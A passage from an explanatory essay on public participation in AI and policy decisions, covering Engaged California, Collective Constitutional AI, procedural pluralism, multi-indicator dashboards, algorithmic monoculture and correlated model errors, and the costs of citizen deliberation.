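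The participants compared 19 policy options and cast 3,977 votes. If 900 people voted, that is between four and five votes each, so most of them probably supported a few options rather than judging all 19. The votes led to an action plan built around the residents' five greatest needs. This kind of method is good at finding widely shared needs, but it could rank low something vital to a small group, such as renters whose landlords do not want to rebuild.

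Marino and Weinberg say the plan is now shaping decisions to put power lines underground, set fire-resistant building standards and speed up permits. They are well placed to know, but they are assessing their own programme. It is also hard to tell what officials would have done anyway. In January 2025, before residents left their first comments, Governor Gavin Newsom had already suspended some permit requirements for rebuilding. To show that the process changed a decision, the state would need to identify something it had not planned to do, or had planned to do differently.

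Moderators of the programme's online debate had to act on fewer than 5 per cent of posts, and most of those were spam. Some officials had expected chaos if they opened the debate to thousands of traumatised people.

In May 2026 the Engaged California programme opened to the whole state and asked people how AI was affecting their work and the economy. The questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), and small groups then discussed the subject live. The California Governor's Office promised in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) that these groups would reflect the state's workforce. Organisers would choose the members by lottery from questionnaire respondents who had said they were interested, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*.

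A lottery among volunteers can't correct for who volunteers. Suppose half of California's nurses are worried about AI, and the worried ones are twice as likely to sign up. Two-thirds of the nurses who volunteer will then be worried, and so will two-thirds of those selected, on average. The organisers could select the right number of nurses and still not notice this imbalance. To reduce it, they would have to start by inviting people at random and then try hard to persuade the reluctant ones to come, for example by paying them.

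Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 people took part, or about 7 in every 100,000 Californians. That would be plenty for a random sample, but these participants chose to join, so their answers are a weak basis for claims about the whole state. Marino told Government Technology that the findings depend on how well the state makes people aware that they can take part.

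The state announced the results on 13 October 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes that participants backed most:

- making AI companies answer for the harm they do
- shielding residents and nature from AI's demand for resources
- safety rules on where and how people can use AI

Officials had asked mainly about jobs, but none of these themes is mainly about jobs. This counts in the programme's favour, because participants were evidently able to raise concerns beyond what they were asked about. The themes are also very broad. Almost everyone can support holding companies accountable, but people disagree about which company should pay for which harm. Marino and Weinberg had said that deliberation would make people confront choices such as whether to protect existing jobs or speed up retraining. A list of popular themes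 does not show which option people preferred or what the losing side said.

Staff could ask a language model which themes were emerging in people's comments, and AI also sorted the comments for the final report. In an earlier round, more than 1,450 of California's roughly 247,000 state employees suggested ways to make government more efficient. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI* explains that analysts first tried to identify the "top solutions" and then switched to themes, with people checking for the AI's errors. The analysts ended up with 10 themes and 65 subthemes.

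The AI results have some official force. An executive order that Newsom signed in May 2026 directs state departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable". This is more than most consultations get, but each department can decide what is practicable. A participant whose proposal is dropped has no obvious way to make anyone reconsider it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Public input can also shape the AI system itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, trains its models partly on a written list of principles it calls a constitution. During training, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace some of the human ratings used in RLHF. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public to write such a list. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues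 describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and screened them for some knowledge of generative AI. The participants used Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and the participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements.

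The organisers then turned the statements into principles. They removed hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible statements and kept those with high support in both groups. They merged overlapping statements and reworded the rest as instructions for choosing between two answers. "The AI should not be racist", for instance, would become an instruction to choose the less racist answer. About half the ideas in the finished list also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's list emphasised impartiality and making the chatbot accessible more, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

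Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and compared them. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. One example of a test question is which of two people is bad with computers when the text doesn't say, and a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype. The two models were equally good at mathematics and understanding language, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. On contentious topics, the public's model was more likely to reframe the question positively where the other would refuse to answer.

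These results show that a company can use a public list of principles without making its model worse at ordinary tasks. They are weaker evidence that the public's principles caused the drop in bias, because a comparison of two models cannot rule out other differences between the training runs. A lower bias score also does not show that the model reflects the participants' values. To find out, researchers would have to show participants the finished model's answers and ask whether it behaved as they had intended.

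The developers kept most of the important choices. They decided which country's residents to ask, which opening statements people saw, how much agreement a statement needed and how to word the principles. They also ran the rest of the training and chose the tests. Requiring agreement removed conflicts between the two groups, who differed, for example, on whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual liberty. The trained model then followed the list of principles without any record of who had objected to what.

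Anthropic also chose which of the resulting principles to adopt. In March 2024, it announced that it had added a principle about respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to Claude's constitution. The wheelchair user might well be grateful, but the participants could not insist on any of the other principles.

### Diverse outputs and the power to object

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes "outcome pluralism" from "procedural pluralism". A system has outcome pluralism if it gives diverse answers, can take different perspectives or reflects the spread of views in a population. It has procedural pluralism if the people affected have some authority over how it works, including its categories, the evidence it uses, how it combines judgments and how its makers evaluate it. A person has "procedural standing" if she can influence, contest, revise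 or appeal decisions about how the system works, rather than only supply data.

A system can have the first kind of pluralism without the second. The council's chatbot might describe the site from the perspectives of a tenant, a doctor and a child, and let residents steer it towards any other viewpoint. All of its descriptions would still rely on a map that marks the pavement as accessible, and no resident could change that map.

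Mushkani works on software that assesses streets and public spaces from pictures. In one project, residents and community organisations produced 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive, and workshops reduced these to six criteria, such as accessibility, safety and comfort. People then made 37,710 comparisons between computer-generated images. The researchers used majority votes to turn the comparisons into training data for an image generator, and people preferred the trained version's images to the original's more often than the reverse. But many comparisons were neutral, which might mean that two designs were equally good, that people disagreed or that the picture did not show enough to judge. A method that learns only from preferences loses these distinctions.

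Another project trained a model to rate how inclusive streets were and applied it to about 45,000 photographs. People had linked inclusiveness to qualities such as acceptance, safety and belonging, but a model that works from photographs can easily give high ratings to streets that look attractive. Somebody would need the authority to say that photographs were the wrong evidence for inclusiveness, since adding more people's ratings would not fix the problem.

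Mushkani distinguishes several degrees of power that organisers often lump together as "participation". The right-hand column applies them to the council's site.

| Power | What residents could do |
|---|---|
| Consultation | Tell the council that the pavement is unsafe |
| Co-design | Help choose the columns in the scoring software |
| Delegated authority | Decide one matter themselves, such as the surface of the paths |
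| Veto or pause | Stop the council from using the scores under agreed conditions |
| Appeal | Require a named official to answer an objection |
| Binding review | Prevent a vote until an agreed review has taken place |

Engaged California is mostly consultation. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI had more influence over the content, which makes it closer to co-design, but they could not stop or appeal anything. Patients who responded to the UK's liver review were also only consulted, and the American lung committee could depart from the weights the public had chosen.

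Giving people more power over a decision is not always better, because if any resident could veto a project, the council would probably never build one. Mushkani also accepts limits on what people may use their standing to demand, such as a model that treats the presence of marginalised people as a sign of danger. Officials who excluded such a demand would have to publish their reason and let people appeal.

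Mushkani acknowledges that there is little evidence that any of this improves decisions. He calls the checklist he built from his ideas for auditing AI systems preliminary, and he has not shown that two auditors using it would reach the same conclusions. His examples come from his own research group's projects, so they show how categories can become fixed but not how often this happens. The distinction is still useful because it stops a company from presenting a variety of answers as if it were a share of power.

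### Several indicators

A council might give residents real authority over its score by letting them vote on what it includes. Thoma (2023), in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, argues that even this can be unfair if the residents' score is the only one.

She compares it to a family deciding where to go on holiday. One child cares only about water and her brothers care only about ice cream. Their parents prepare a dossier about the destinations, with a long chapter on ice cream and nothing about beaches. When the girl complains, the family votes on its priorities, and ice cream wins. The dossier now reflects a democratic choice, but the girl still doesn't know which places have a beach. She can't argue well for any destination, propose a compromise or form an alliance with someone who likes the same place for another reason.

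Thoma calls this problem epistemic inequality. Democracies inevitably make decisions that some citizens dislike, but those citizens should still be able to argue as equals and hold the government to account. To do that, they need information about what matters to them as well as what matters to the majority.

Her main real example is inflation. The UK's best-known measure, the Consumer Price Index, tracks the prices of about 700 goods and services and gives more weight to households that spend more. Suppose one household spends £800 a week and its prices rise by 4 per cent, while another spends £200 and its prices rise by 12 per cent. Inflation is 5.6 per cent if weighted by spending and 8 per cent if each household counts equally. Both figures are valid, but a campaigner will find it much harder to argue for helping the poorer household if officials publish only the first.

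Anti-poverty campaigners did complain, partly because the index included too few of the cheap supermarket products that poor families buy. In 2022, the Office for National Statistics announced new indices for different types of household, which count each household equally, and a separate index for the cheapest versions of everyday items.

Thoma recommends two ways of doing this more widely. One is a dashboard, which shows several indicators without combining them. New Zealand's dashboard covers 12 dimensions of well-being, including health, housing and cultural identity. The other is an index with adjustable weights, such as the OECD's Better Life Index, which lets each user decide how much each of 11 dimensions counts. The town could publish a dashboard for the three projects and let residents try their own weights. If the clinic came first under most of them, the council would know that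 people with different priorities could support it. If not, each resident could at least see what she would lose under the council's choice.

Somebody still has to choose what goes on the dashboard, and a value that nobody measures won't appear on it. Thoma acknowledges this, and adds that too many indicators would make a dashboard hard to use. Officials could also choose a project for their own reasons and then cite whichever indicator makes it look good. They could prevent this by announcing which indicators they will use, and how, before the results come in. The council would then decide using its own weights, and residents would still have the other figures to use in arguments at the next election.

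Thoma's proposal requires much less of people than an assembly does, since nobody has to attend a meeting. A group that lost the vote this year can also keep using the figures for as long as officials publish them, but publishing figures on a dashboard does not oblige anyone to respond.

### When many bodies consult the same model

Disagreement can also survive because different bodies decide separately. If one council overlooks wheelchair users, a neighbouring council may notice them. This protection weakens if both councils get their advice from the same software.

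Suppose three housing associations screen applicants, and each wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the people who qualify. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same qualified person is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If they all use the same software and make exactly the same errors, it is 20 per cent. For 1,000 qualified people who apply to all three, the expected results are:

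| Number of associations that wrongly reject a person | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 800 |
| One | 384 | 0 |
| Two | 96 | 0 |
| All three | 8 | 200 |

Both columns contain 600 wrongful rejections, so an inspector who checked each association separately would find no difference between them. But almost everyone who qualifies gets an offer from at least one association when the errors are independent, while 200 qualified people get none when the errors are shared.

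The comparison changes if the shared software is more accurate. If it wrongly rejected only 5 per cent of qualified applicants, there would be 150 wrongful rejections instead of 600, but 50 people would be rejected everywhere instead of 8. Which result is better depends on how bad it is to receive no offer at all, which may be very bad for a family that needs a home.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can leave organisations worse off even by their own standards. In their model, two employers each hire one person and can rank the candidates with either a shared algorithm or their own separate judgment. They prove that both employers may choose the algorithm because it is more accurate, yet hire worse employees on average than if neither had used it.

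For example, two councils might each need a planner, and there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whoever hires them. The councils choose in a random order. Each council's own interviews put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the software does so 60 per cent of the time. (The figures assume that each swap of two neighbours away from the correct order makes a ranking half as likely with interviews, and 0.46 times as likely with the software.) The average value of the person hired is then:

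| Methods | First council | Second council |
|---|---|---|
| Both interview | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| First uses software, second interviews | 6.38 | 6.14 |
| Both use software | 6.18 | 6.18 |

Each council gets a better planner by using the software, whatever the other council does. But when both use it, each does slightly worse than if both held interviews. If the software underrates the best candidate, the council that chooses second would use the same faulty list, whereas interviewing the candidates itself would give it another chance to notice her.

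The loss in this example is very small. It would disappear if the software put the best candidate first 61 per cent of the time, because the extra accuracy would make up for the lack of variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such losses can happen, but not that they are common. Their measure of welfare includes only the quality of the people hired, so it leaves out the harm to someone whom every employer rejects for the same bad reason.

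Models from different companies may still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

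Answers to open-ended questions show a similar pattern. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang, Yuanjun Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver. Such similarity would matter more if every council that asked what to build on an empty site got the same four considerations. Newer models may give more varied answers than the ones in these studies, but nobody should assume so without testing them.

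Shared software can make it easier to object. If a thousand councils use one model, a charity can test it for bias against disabled people and demand one correction that helps everybody, whereas it could not investigate a thousand committees. This works only if the charity has access to the model and the developer has to respond. Otherwise, the councils have given up the variety of separate committees without making it easier to object.

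A council that wants its members to keep some independence from a model could have them write down their own reasons before they see its advice. It could also send somebody to the site. Two models that use the same map are likely to miss the same kerb, so different sources of evidence may help more than different models.

### Cost, delay and authority

These designs all take time and money, and organisers often leave participants to supply much of both. Mushkani warns that communities may do unpaid work, struggle with inaccessible meetings or tire of consultations. The wheelchair user could spend her weekends explaining pavements to officials. Whoever relies on her knowledge ought to pay her for it and keep a record, so that the next department does not have to ask her again.

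Paying residents to take part is affordable for a big decision. If the council paid 30 residents £100 a day to meet on four Saturdays, it would spend £12,000, or 0.3 per cent of a £4 million project. Staff, rooms and childcare would add to that. The same panel would cost too much for a small decision, such as choosing a bench. National citizens' assemblies cost much more. France's convention on climate policy, which brought together 150 people chosen by lot for seven sessions in 2019 and 2020, cost more than €5 million.

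The French convention also shows what can happen when participants work hard but have no authority. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. But he immediately rejected a few of the 149 proposals, and the government weakened others. Many members were angry, and at their last meeting they gave the government's response low marks. A government should not promise participants more power than they will have, though it may have good reasons to reject what 150 unelected people recommend.

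The German-speaking region of Belgium gives citizens' assemblies more than an advisory role, but their recommendations aren't binding. Since 2019, a permanent council of citizens has chosen topics for assemblies whose members are drawn by lot. The regional parliament must debate an assembly's recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. This comes close to meeting Longino's second condition, though the rules can't make politicians consider the recommendations with an open mind.

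Fake participants threaten every kind of design. The Carnegie Endowment, a partner in Engaged California, warns that the case for using AI in public deliberation fails if people can't trust that the contributions come from real people. Impersonating a member of a panel that meets in person is harder than submitting a thousand fake comments online. Checking identities helps, but it can keep away people who have reason to fear the authorities, such as tenants without secure immigration status.

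Delay affects people unequally. A right to pause the project would let the wheelchair user stop the council from approving a clinic that some patients couldn't reach. It would also let homeowners who dislike the flats delay them with repeated objections while forty families stay on the housing list. A time limit and a duty to propose a remedy would make that kind of obstruction harder, but the council would need to set both before anyone knew which project would be paused.
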